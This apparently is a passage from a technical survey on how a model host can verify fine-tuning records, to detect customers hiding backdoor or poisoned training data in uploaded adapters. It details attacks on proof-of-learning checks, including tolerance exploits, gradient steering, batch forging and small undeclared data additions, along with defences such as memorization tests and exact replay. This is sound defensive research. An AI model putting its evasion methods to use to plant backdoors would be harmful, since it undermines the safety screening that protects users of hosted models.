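The most direct repair is to make the tolerance depend on how far the weights moved. Let g be the move in the record and g′ the move in the host's rerun. Fang and colleagues propose accepting the interval only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the move and α is a constant that the host chooses. In the worked example, the recorded move has length 0.001 and the rerun has a length of almost zero. The difference between them is 0.001, while the tolerance is almost zero, so the host rejects the interval.

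With α = 1, this rule rejected both the infinitesimal-update records and those made by altering images. It also accepted honest training at a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual in all five runs. This matters for fine-tuning, where honest updates are small and a stricter tolerance might reject them. Zhang and colleagues had earlier considered using a large tolerance early in training and a smaller one later, but they noted that an attacker could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together.

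Fang and colleagues prove that, for any share of honest updates the verifier wants to accept, a smallest tolerance exists at each step. They can't say how to calculate it, because it depends on the machine and the software. They do not claim that their own rule is the best possible, and they leave open whether an attacker could get past even the best rule.

Setting α = 1 would also let a customer hide large changes. The difference between the two moves can be almost as long as the move itself, and their directions can differ by up to 60 degrees. Suppose the hidden examples in the Llama adapter account for five steps' worth of movement, and the customer spreads it evenly over all 19 intervals. This adds about a quarter of a step to each interval. An interval's 100 honest steps would add up to 100 step lengths if they all pointed the same way, and to about 10 if their directions were random,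 so the extra change would be between 0.3% and 3% of the interval's total movement. The host would have to set α well below 0.03 to be sure of noticing it, and rounding errors might make that impossible.

### Random checks and financial penalties

A host can avoid the attack on the largest-update rule by choosing intervals at random, but only if it chooses after the customer has committed to the whole record. The customer then can't arrange for the host to check only genuine updates. However, the chance of checking any given false interval is only as large as the fraction of intervals the host reruns. If one of the adapter's 19 intervals is false, a host that reruns five has a 26% chance of including it.

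In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) accept that random checks will miss some cheating, and try to make cheating unprofitable instead. They designed their scheme for a blockchain where people earn a reward for training models. The protocol assigns the random seed, and the trainer posts a hash of the weights after every stage of training. The verifier then picks a few stages at random, asks for the weights before and after each one, and reruns the training for those stages.

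In their analysis, a dishonest trainer cheats to save computation. A trainer who skips half the stages saves half the computation but has only about a one-in-eight chance of passing three random checks. A trainer who skips one stage out of 19 saves about 5% and escapes detection 84% of the time. Even then, cheating is a bad bet if the reward at least covers the cost of training, because the 16% chance of losing the reward outweighs the 5% saving.

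This relationship fails for a customer who wants to plant a backdoor. Such a customer may need to falsify only one stage, and would then have an 84% chance of escaping detection and still get the full benefit. Zhao and colleagues discuss additions for attackers with other motives, but their incentive guarantee applies to rational attackers who want to cut costs.

Zhao and colleagues also say that assigned seeds replace the tolerance, but seeds fix only the order of the batches and other random choices, and different machines can still round differently. In a footnote, they acknowledge this and recommend high-precision arithmetic and a tolerance too low for any meaningful attack, though a host would still have to find such a value.

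Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, include other motives in their calculation. They consider a contractor who trains a model for its owner and leaves a deposit, part or all of which is forfeited if a random audit finds a false interval. Honest work pays better than cheating if the forfeited amount L satisfies

L > [(C_honest − C_cheat) + (1 − p)V] / (p − f) − R

Here C_honest and C_cheat are the costs of training honestly and of cheating, p is the chance that the audit detects cheating, and f is the chance that an honest record fails. V is the contractor's private gain from cheating, and R is the payment for the job.

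A customer who uploads a backdoored model saves nothing on training, and a host doesn't pay customers to upload models, so the first term and R both drop out. If the audit has a 5% chance of detecting the false interval and honest records fail 0.5% of the time, the deposit must exceed 21 times V. The host can't reliably estimate V because it doesn't know what a stranger could gain from the hidden behavior. It can lower the required deposit by raising p, and when training takes little compute, it can do that by rerunning everything.

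### What changes when training starts from public weights

Repeating the Llama adapter's training takes little compute, so the host can check all 19 intervals instead of selecting some by the largest-update rule or at random. The customer can no longer hide a false interval among unchecked ones, but the host must do as much training as the customer did.

The starting point is also easier to check with an adapter, because the host knows the base weights and can fix the starting values of A and B. A random start lets the attacker choose among countless sets of weights, since the statistical test only rules out those with the wrong distribution. With an adapter, the host only has to check that the customer started from the published Llama file, so it doesn't need a proof of how Meta trained the model.

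But a known starting point also brings the honest and dishonest results closer together. Fang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use genuine training updates to move a model toward stolen weights. They tried updates from every individual training example, both from a new random start and after 200 epochs of training, and none brought the model closer. This is some evidence that a thief can't easily construct a valid history for someone else's model. The result probably doesn't carry over to a customer whose clean and poisoned adapters start from the same weights and share nearly all their data. Most honest updates would then move the adapter toward the poisoned version, and the customer would have only a small difference left to hide within the tolerance.

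For the same reason, d_ref is a poor guide to how much difference a host should tolerate. It measures how far apart two honest runs end up when their seeds differ. An adapter trained with the same seed on a few extra examples could easily be closer than that to the clean adapter. The host should instead measure how much honest reruns of this kind of fine-tuning differ when only the hardware changes, and set the tolerance just above that.

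Su and colleagues tested how much room a distance-based tolerance leaves in this setting. They trained about 25 million weights in one layer of Qwen3-4B, a public language model with four billion weights, on a standard set of instructions. Their attacker follows the declared training but adds a second gradient that pushes the model toward chosen wrong answers:

G_attack = G_normal + λ · G_target

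The attacker makes λ as large as possible without failing the check. For the comparison with proof-of-learning, the check compared the Euclidean distance between the recorded and rerun weights with a tolerance set from honest reruns on different GPUs. The same test was run on the text classifier BERT-large and the image classifier ResNet-152. The table gives the share of attacks that changed the model's answer to the one the attacker chose.

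| Steps between checkpoints | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Honest reruns drift further apart over longer intervals, so longer intervals need a larger tolerance, which an attacker can exploit. The Llama adapter's whole training run took fewer than 2,000 steps, so a host that compared only its first and last weights would be roughly in the bottom row of the table. A host that checked every 100 steps would be in the middle.

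These attacks had an easy goal. Su and colleagues chose cases in which the model's top two choices were almost tied, and counted an attack as successful if the second choice overtook the first. Installing a backdoor that reliably responds to a trigger would probably take a larger change. But the attacker had to stay within a tolerance calibrated on real hardware, and the result was hard to detect from outside. In a separate test, Su and colleagues targeted ten answers in Qwen3-4B over a 10,000-step run. All ten changed, while overall next-token accuracy differed from that of a normal run by 0.024 percentage points.

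### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues propose a different comparison. After rerunning an interval, the verifier uses the same batch to compute the gradient at both its own final weights and the recorded ones, then compares the two gradients number by number. It checks that no part of the distribution of differences, from the smallest to the largest, exceeds a boundary. This comparison is designed to reveal a large change to a few weights, which a single distance can hide among millions of small changes.

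They set the boundary by running honest training on ten kinds of GPU, recording the largest differences, and tripling them. When they reused a boundary for other datasets, input lengths, layers or GPUs, it rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals. Within a dataset, it rejected at most 0.1%.

The check detected every instance of four kinds of shortcut, including leaving out a tenth of a batch and changing a single token of the input. The attack with the added gradient never succeeded against it at any checkpoint interval up to 2,000 steps. With a checkpoint at every step, the largest λ that passed was around one millionth, compared with one ten-thousandth under the distance check. Auditing 5% of a long training run, with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart and five verifiers, added 14.3% to the amount of computation.

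Su and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that a host could keep some tolerance and still detect hidden training, but they limit their claim to deviations that show up in the gradient. A backdoor is meant to leave the model's behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged, so a gradient computed on an ordinary batch might reveal little of it. The customer also knows in advance which batch the verifier will use, because the declared data order determines it, and could try to design the hidden change around that batch. Su and colleagues' adaptive attack pushed the model toward wrong answers on particular inputs, and did not try to install a trigger in this way.

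They also exclude attacks on the optimizer's internal state, such as AdamW's running averages, which affect every later update. If a host accepts the customer's averages at each checkpoint within a tolerance, the customer can hide small changes there too. The host could instead continue from its own averages, but it would then be repeating the run from the beginning, and its rounding errors would accumulate.

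Other recent designs avoid comparing weights after a rerun, but not all of them prove that the weights came from the declared dataset. *PoLO* (2025) replaces replay with a chain of watermarks, which are hidden patterns that the trainer puts into the weights. The verifier checks that each checkpoint contains the watermark derived from the previous one and that the model is accurate enough. This rules out attacks on replay, but it also removes the link to the dataset, because a customer could insert the correct watermarks while training on any data. Liu and Sharma keep that link and aim to replace trust in the whole training run with trust in a series of hashing steps that take little compute. Their verifier needs the complete initial state of the training, which a host could have if the host itself fixed the base weights, the adapter's starting values and the seed.

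For a fine-tuning run this small, removing the tolerance may work better than refining it. If the customer's and host's machines could be made to round identically, the host could rerun all 1,875 steps and compare a single hash at the end. The customer could then no longer pass off a hidden change as rounding error, but the host would still have to ask whether a different dataset could have produced the same weights.

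## Tying weights to one dataset

Proof-of-learning can help settle who trained a model, but a host needs to know which data the customer used. If a harmless dataset and a harmful one could both produce the same adapter, the customer could train on the harmful one and submit a valid training record for the other. The host therefore needs evidence that no dataset other than the declared one could have produced the weights.

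### Proving which data was used

Shavit (2023) set out this stricter problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, as part of a plan for governments to check large training runs. In what Shavit calls a Proof-of-Training-Transcript, the trainer hands over the ordered data, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier must accept the true transcript with high probability. A protocol is "J-efficient" if verification takes at most J units of computing time, and "F-hard" if nobody can produce a false transcript that reliably passes in less than F units. F has to be much larger than the computing time needed for training, because a trainer with something to hide may be willing to use twice that much.

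Shavit counts a transcript as false only if it differs from the true one by at least a chosen number of added or deleted examples, or by a chosen change in the settings. A government looking for a large secret training run could set that number high, but a host worried about 25 backdoor examples would have to set it at 25 or lower.

Shavit leaves the design of a secure protocol to others but suggests that trainers commit to their data before training, when they don't yet know which weights a false training history would have to produce. Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. A host would find it harder to keep tests secret, because a customer could submit many adapters and learn which records fail.

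Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a public trust that would license training data to AI companies. The trust would have to verify that a company had used its data and nothing else. To check that the company had used the data, the trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and answers in it, and later test whether the model gives the planted answers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a company could pass this check by training on the trust's data together with its own. To check that the company had used nothing else, they rely on proof-of-learning, which they note has no formal security guarantee. A host could plant answers in a declared dataset in the same way, but a customer who added 25 hidden examples would still pass.

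### Swapping batches after training

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how a trainer might replace the data in a training record without changing the model. The paper is about unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of someone's data from a model, for example by retraining without it. To avoid retraining, a company could keep all its checkpoints and edit only the list of batches. Wherever a batch contains the person's data, the company would list another batch that would have moved the weights in almost the same way.

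Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A forged batch x̃ᵢ passes the verifier's check if

d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, x̃ᵢ)) ≤ ε

where g carries out one training step from the recorded weights wᵢ, d is the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the verifier's tolerance.

Forging is possible because a basic training step depends only on the average gradient of the batch. Single examples can move the weights in very different directions, but the averages of large batches resemble one another. Let σ² be the variance of the updates from single examples. The chance that the average update over b examples lies at least ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). If the average updates of two batches both lie within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other, so either batch could replace the other at that tolerance.

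Larger batches are therefore easier to forge. The typical distance from the mean shrinks with the square root of the batch size, and is about eight times smaller for 1,000 examples than for the Llama adapter's 16. Thudi and colleagues also prove a more general result about a trainer who can choose any batch size and keep drawing new examples. At any tolerance above zero, this trainer can extend almost any dataset into one that a second dataset could forge, even if the two share no examples.

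In Thudi and colleagues' practical attack, the attacker replaces a batch by drawing many random batches from the remaining data, computing the training step for each, and keeping the batch whose result is closest to the recorded checkpoint. They tested it on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. With batches of 1,000, the forged steps missed the recorded weights by about 10⁻⁶. When the attacker could draw on only 1,000 images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. They did not say how large an error a verifier should accept, and they warned that their attack might fail against some checks.

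*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes an attacker who uses forged records to deny having trained on a particular example. Reusing forged batches across many examples made the method about a thousand times more efficient. It produced records that met the researchers' criteria for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data, and Kong and colleagues prove that forging such examples is impossible in linear models.

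Their exception could help a host. An example that teaches a model to obey a trigger phrase would probably be an outlier, and there may be no combination of ordinary examples with the same effect on the weights. But a customer could write hidden examples that closely resemble the declared ones, which might be easier to replace.

### Comparing forging errors with rounding errors

A forged batch is convincing only if its error looks like the rounding differences between honest reruns. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured both kinds of error. They trained four small models, with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, on tables, images and text, and reran each recorded step ten times. For LeNet on MNIST, honest reruns differed from the record by about 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU and about 10⁻⁷ on a different type of GPU.

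They then forged batches using the methods from earlier papers. When the attacker had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at the standard 32-bit precision. When the attacker replaced a single example, the error ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest level. A verifier who had measured the honest error on the right hardware would have caught most of these forgeries.

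Lower numerical precision makes forged batches harder to distinguish from honest rounding error. Many developers train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds more coarsely. In bfloat16, honest errors for LeNet rose to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Forging a whole batch still produced errors about 100 times larger, but replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than rounding error. A customer would have the best chance of forging the record by training in bfloat16 and putting no more than one hidden example in each batch.

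Suliman and colleagues also found that an example was easiest to replace when the model already predicted it well. Such an example has a small gradient and contributes little to the batch average, so another well-predicted example can take its place. A customer hiding a backdoor would have to forge every appearance of the hidden examples. The first appearances would be the hardest to forge, because the model has not yet learned the backdoor and the examples still have large gradients.

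Suliman and colleagues then asked whether two different batches could ever produce exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, a simple type of neural network, they prove that this cannot happen when each batch holds one example with an ordinary class label. Larger batches can have infinitely many exact substitutes if

db > d₁(d + b)

where d is the number of input values per example, b the batch size and d₁ the width of the first hidden layer. This condition can hold only if the first hidden layer has fewer units than the batch has examples. Even then, the substitutes usually contain impossible values, such as pixels outside the permitted range. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid ones and conjecture that none exists.

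Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, support this view with a more general calculation. They show that, under some conditions on the model, the volume of data points able to imitate a given gradient shrinks roughly as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the dimension of the data and r depends on the model's gradients. If d − r is 100, a tenfold reduction in the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 10⁵⁰. An attacker is thus extremely unlikely to find a substitute by chance. Dixit and colleagues argue that attackers would have to construct unusual data, which statistical tests could detect.

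The theory only partly reassures a host, because a rare substitute may still be easy to construct. The theory also treats data as continuous, whereas text consists of tokens from a fixed list. This probably makes forging harder, but none of these papers tested an adapter on a large language model.

The papers disagree less than they appear to. Thudi and colleagues show that a record alone can't exclude every other dataset once the verifier allows some error. Suliman and colleagues show that the known attacks usually leave errors that a careful verifier would notice. How well a host can tell forgeries from honest records depends on how well it knows the size of the errors that honest training produces. In one of their examples, a verifier sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after tests on its own GPU, then rejects an honest customer whose different GPU produced errors of up to 10⁻⁶. If the verifier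 raises the tolerance, some forgeries may pass. The host can reduce the problem by telling customers which hardware and software to use.

The host can also fix the batch size and the order of the data before training, so the customer can't search for a better batch afterward. That search works because the attacker chooses which examples to list in each batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) even lets the substitute batch differ in size from the original, since only the gradients have to match.

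### Deriving the order from the dataset

Choi and colleagues use this idea in their Proof-of-Training-Data, which they define by two conditions. Suppose the dataset D* produced the weights W*. The verifier must accept the honest record with probability at least 1 − δ₁. It must also reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any false record that names a dataset D ≠ D* and that an attacker could feasibly compute. Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be small. Choi and colleagues can't prove that their protocol meets the second condition, so they test it against a range of attacks.

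A trivial false record would declare the finished weights as the starting point and report no training at all. Other attacks use a carefully chosen start, or examples constructed to push the weights in a particular direction. To prevent these, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, ∘ means joining values end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that lets the trainer repeat the experiment with a different seed. Two public generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples.

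Changing one character in one example changes s, which reshuffles the order of examples for the entire run. The customer can't know this order until the dataset is final, so they can't train privately and then construct a dataset to match.

For the Llama adapter, the seed would set the starting values of matrix A and the order of the 10,000 examples in each epoch. Matrix B would start at zero as usual. The host should probably choose s_rand itself, after it has received the hash of the dataset, because a 32-bit s_rand would otherwise give the customer about 4.3 billion orders to choose from.

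Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that finding a second valid training history is hard. Large neural networks can end up at many different sets of weights, so training from a random start is unlikely to reach one particular set. The argument fails for linear models, where every start leads to nearly the same weights. The host prescribes an adapter's starting weights, so it can rule out a hand-picked start without this argument.

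The whole dataset must exist before training so that the seed can be computed. This rules out most reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training examples as it goes. If the data arrives in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each. A seed also can't stop a customer from following the prescribed order while inserting batches from a second dataset. The declared examples would all appear in the right places, and the record would omit the inserted batches.

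### Testing for memorization

To check the order without rerunning the training, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly becomes better at predicting the examples it has just seen. They define a memorization score for example d at checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average loss on validation examples − loss on d

The validation examples are ones that the trainer leaves out of training. In this protocol, they are the last examples in the order that the seed produces. A score above zero means that the model predicts d better than it predicts unseen text. The change in the score over one segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints, is

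ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average validation loss falls from 2.10 to 2.05 over one segment, while the loss on one example falls from 2.08 to 1.93. The example's score rises from 0.02 to 0.12, so ΔM is 0.10. If the customer used the example in that segment, its score should jump there and then gradually decline.

One test uses these jumps to check the declared order. The verifier samples examples from the segment and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order is unrelated to the real one, about half should be above the median. With 100 sampled examples, 65 or more would exceed the median by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

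Another test limits how much declared data the trainer could have skipped. An example that the model never trained on should behave like a validation example. By definition, 10% of validation examples fall below the 10th percentile of the validation set's ΔM values. The verifier counts what share of the segment's examples fall below the same value. If κ is the fraction of the segment that the trainer skipped, and p is the chosen percentile written as a fraction, then

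κ ≤ (share of the segment's examples below the percentile) / p

If 4% of the segment falls below the 10th percentile, the trainer skipped at most 40% of it. The true fraction could be much smaller, because some examples with a low ΔM may have been in the training data. The estimate can also be slightly too low, because it relies on samples and assumes that the trainer skipped examples at random.

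The verifier also measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighboring checkpoints. An unusually large move suggests that the trainer joined two runs together or used extra data. The verifier then reruns the suspicious segments, along with some random ones to establish the size of a normal move.

### What the tests detected

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run covered slightly less than one epoch in 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined the public checkpoints of three Pythia language models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had published the exact order of the training data.

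In the GPT-2 run, average memorization of each segment peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the real data order with a random one. Testing 1% of the data was usually enough to detect the pattern, and sometimes 0.1% was enough. The pattern was clearer in larger models. It weakened late in training as the learning rate fell. By the end of training, it was faint in the 70-million-parameter model but still visible in the largest model.

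They then simulated several false records on GPT-2:

| False record | Simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Switched to a second run after the 9th checkpoint | The weights jumped, and memorization of earlier segments disappeared |
| Invented checkpoints | Trained to the 5th checkpoint, then moved in a straight line to the final weights | Validation loss looked normal, but the declared data left no memorization pattern |
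| Skipped data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | The estimated limit on skipped data rose, even at 5% |
| Added data from the same source | Used 50% more web text in one segment | Memorization looked normal, but the weights moved unusually far |
| Added data from another source | Used 5% more data, taken from GitHub, in one segment | Memorization looked normal, but the weights moved unusually far |

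The result for invented checkpoints helps detect the straight-line records that exploited the tolerance in proof-of-learning. Their checkpoints won't show memorization of batches the trainer never used, and the verifier can check this without rerunning any training.

These tests require about 1.3% of the original training computation. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on 1% of the examples at two checkpoints, and on two comparison samples of the same size. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so the four sets of loss calculations take 4 × 1% ÷ 3. Rerunning suspicious segments adds to this total.

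### Small additions

The memorization tests can't detect added data directly, because the verifier can only compute the loss on examples it has. In their simulations, Choi and colleagues detected the additions from the size of the weight changes, but they acknowledge that this would miss a modest addition to a few segments. The protocol also fails to detect small edits to the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that a trainer might hide a larger change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than declared, though they did not test this.

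The additions they caught were much larger than those that would worry a host. One GPT-2 segment contains about 490 million tokens, so even a 5% addition is about 25 million tokens. The Llama adapter's entire run was only 15 million. The 25 hidden examples from the earlier illustration, each 500 tokens long and used three times in training, come to 37,500 tokens.

A comparison by proportion is less favorable to the customer only if the customer puts the hidden examples close together. All five batches of hidden examples in one interval of 100 steps would add 5% to that interval, the same share as in the GitHub experiment. The customer could reduce this to 1% per interval by putting each batch in a different one. The customer could also mix the hidden examples into ordinary batches, so that there would be no separate hidden steps.

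A customer could hide the extra movement by deleting some declared examples to make room. The test for skipped data is meant to catch this, but the host would not notice if the customer replaced only one batch of 16 in an interval of 1,600 examples. About 1.6 of the missing examples would fall below the 10th percentile. If an honest interval had 64 examples there, that number would vary by about 8 by chance.

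This gap matters more to a host than most of the attacks that the protocol catches. Joined runs and invented checkpoints mainly help someone without a real training history, and the customer has one. The host has already screened the declared data, so it can usually tolerate a customer who skips some of it, unless the customer promised to include safety examples. A customer who wants a harmful model has the most to gain from declaring an acceptable dataset, training on all of it, and adding a little undeclared data. The resulting model would also perform the declared task well, so the host would have no obvious reason to investigate.

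Liu and Sharma make the same criticism of memorization tests. In their own system, a verifier can ask whether the trainer used a particular piece of text, and the answer comes from the signed record of each step, not from the model's behavior. A host could query for text from a known list of banned documents, but not for examples that the customer wrote and never disclosed. To rule those out, the host would have to rely on the record being complete, which the system tests by replaying some of the steps.

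### Whether the signal would hold for an adapter

The memorization tests might still catch cruder false records for adapters, but Choi and colleagues tried them only on models trained from scratch, which updates all the weights. An adapter run is much shorter, repeats the same examples, and changes only a small set of added weights.

Some of their results are encouraging. They trained GPT-2 for two epochs, with a new random order in each, and the signal was present in both. The statistical test of the order needs at least two checkpoints per epoch, and a customer who saves the Llama adapter every 100 steps would have about six. The signal was also clearer in larger models, and Llama 3.1 8B is eight times the size of the largest model they tested. However, they warn that the tests may need adjusting for models trained on less data for many epochs. The falling learning rate could also weaken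 the signal late in the run.

Repeated examples make the test for skipped data harder to interpret. Its formula assumes that a skipped example behaves like one the model has never seen. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on every declared example, so an example skipped in that epoch would start out partly memorized and gradually become less so. The host might still see a difference, but it couldn't calculate the skipped fraction directly from the formula.

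Fine-tuning data can also be uniform. If all 10,000 examples are customer-service replies in one format, training on some of them will improve the model's predictions for the others, including the validation examples. The memorization score measures only the additional improvement on the examples the model has just seen, which could be small. A host would have to run honest adapters on similar data to find out how large it is.

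Sampling also saves much less computation on a small run. One percent of a GPT-2 segment is nearly 5 million tokens, but 1% of an interval in the adapter run is only 16 examples, too few for a dependable test. The host could instead test all 1,600 examples, computing the loss on each at the checkpoints before and after the interval. Those two calculations would take about two-thirds as much computation as ordinary training, but about as much as LoRA training, which skips the gradients for the frozen base weights. Replaying every step would take about the same computation and would also reveal the effect of undeclared examples, if the host could distinguish it from rounding error.

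## Replaying training exactly

Researchers have found several ways to remove rounding differences between machines, so an honest rerun gives exactly the same weights as the original run. A host can then set its tolerance to zero.

### Why two GPUs disagree

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two Nvidia GPUs computed (65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) + (−65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001). The correct answer is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020, while the L40S returned 0.

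GPUs differ in several ways that lead to such results:

- **Order of addition.** GPU software has several programs, called kernels, that do the same operation but may add numbers in different orders, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that it chooses among them according to the GPU and the size of the matrices. Some kernels also let each of the GPU's many small processors add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change between runs on the same machine.
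- **Rounding inside the chip.** Nvidia does not document exactly how its matrix-multiplication units round. Badash and colleagues worked it out by feeding the units carefully chosen numbers. The Ampere generation adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while the Hopper generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit.
- **Random numbers.** The same seed can produce different random numbers on different GPUs. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, compared five GPU types and found that one function in PyTorch, a common training framework, gave identical results only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. This affects dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a model.

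*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and a reproducible one also gives that result on different hardware. Most training frameworks have a deterministic mode, but it does not make them reproducible.

Determinism may be enough for a host. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights from repeated runs on the same type of GPU, although Jia and colleagues could not with the settings they tried in 2021. A host could therefore ask customers to use one specified GPU type and set of software for the final run. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a slowdown of only 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, Nvidia's training library. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training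 software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic end to end.

Exact replay can also cover reinforcement learning, where Choi and colleagues' data-derived seed mostly doesn't work. If every calculation repeats exactly, the model generates the same examples during training. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page lists the settings for repeating this generation and includes a script for a small language model.

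### What an exact match establishes

Suppose the host fixes the base weights, the adapter's starting values, the training program and the seed, then runs all 1,875 steps on the declared dataset. If the resulting adapter has the same hash as the customer's upload, honest training on the declared data produces exactly those weights, so it no longer matters what the customer did in private. A hidden example or manual edit that changed even one weight in the final adapter would have changed the hash.

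Exact replay defeats the attacks that exploit a tolerance. In the infinitesimal-update attack, each recorded checkpoint differed slightly from the host's rerun, so the first interval would fail if the tolerance were zero. A forged batch would have to produce exactly the same update as the real one, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that there is no efficient way to find such a batch.

The host doesn't even need the customer's checkpoints unless the hashes differ, in which case the checkpoints show where the two runs separated.

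The disadvantage of exact replay is that a trivial difference, such as another version of a software library, can make an honest customer fail the check. The hash alone doesn't show whether a mismatch came from a different library version or a backdoor.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues made training produce matching results on different types of GPU. In their scenario, a client pays a company to train a model and later suspects the company of tampering with it. An auditor then repeats the training. For an uploaded adapter, the customer would be the trainer and the host would be the auditor.

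The trainer computes each layer's output with 64-bit numbers and then rounds it to 32 bits. Results from different GPUs usually differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit output, so rounding removes most differences. Rounding fails when two results lie on either side of the midpoint between adjacent 32-bit numbers, just as 0.4999 and 0.5001 round to 0 and 1 when rounded to whole numbers.

To handle these cases, the trainer keeps a log with one entry for every number it rounds. An entry is 0 for "rounded down", 2 for "rounded up" and 1 for "ignore". The auditor repeats the calculation and, if its own rounding went the other way, follows the log. The trainer writes 0 or 2 only when the 64-bit result was far enough from the nearest 32-bit number. It writes 1 when the result was close to that number, because both GPUs will round to it anyway and copying the direction could introduce an error.

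The method was tested by training the image classifier ResNet-50 from scratch and by fine-tuning GPT-2. The trainer and auditor ended with identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types. Rounding without the log did not achieve this.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24 s | 8 s |
| Training with a log | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditing | 31 s | 13.5 s |
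| Compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Entries the auditor needed | about 25 | about 21 |

The log for the Llama adapter would be unwieldy. GPT-2's log took 20 MB for a batch of 512 tokens, so 15 million tokens would take almost 600 GB at the same rate. Llama's log would be far larger because Llama computes many more numbers per token. Llama's base weights would also take up 64 GB in 64-bit form.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, add that nothing guarantees that the differences between GPUs will stay within the extra digits.

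A dishonest trainer could also manipulate the log. If the auditor's result is near a midpoint in n places, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't use this choice to insert a chosen backdoor, because all of those models come from the correct data and settings. They also found that models trained on different GPUs were about 120 times closer together than models trained with the data in different orders. But they leave a full analysis to future work, and 20 choices per step would total 37,500 over the adapter's run. A host using this method should follow the log only where its own result is close to a midpoint.

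### Settling a dispute

If the two runs do not match, the host may want to show the customer, or a court, where they diverged. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, both sides hash the weights at regular intervals and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots differ, the two sides compare the two hashes directly below, follow the first one that differs, and repeat. With a hash for each of the 1,875 steps, they need about 11 rounds to find the first step where they disagree. A judge can then rerun that step instead of the whole training run.

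Arun and colleagues use a similar search in refereed training, where a client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee finds the mistake in two phases:

1. The trainers send hashes of a few checkpoints. The referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ, and the trainers rerun it with more frequent checkpoints until they have narrowed the dispute to one step. With 20 checkpoints per round, this means repeating less than 6% of the training.
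2. The trainers send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if necessary, computes it.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. A host without spare GPUs could therefore hire another company to repeat the customer's training and act as referee itself. The referee will identify the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If both are dishonest and submit the same false result, the host will accept it, so the host shouldn't let the customer choose the second trainer.

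### Making different hardware agree

Refereed training requires honest trainers to get identical results even if they use different GPUs. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, to make this possible. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps computes many entries at once but always adds the terms within each entry in the same order.

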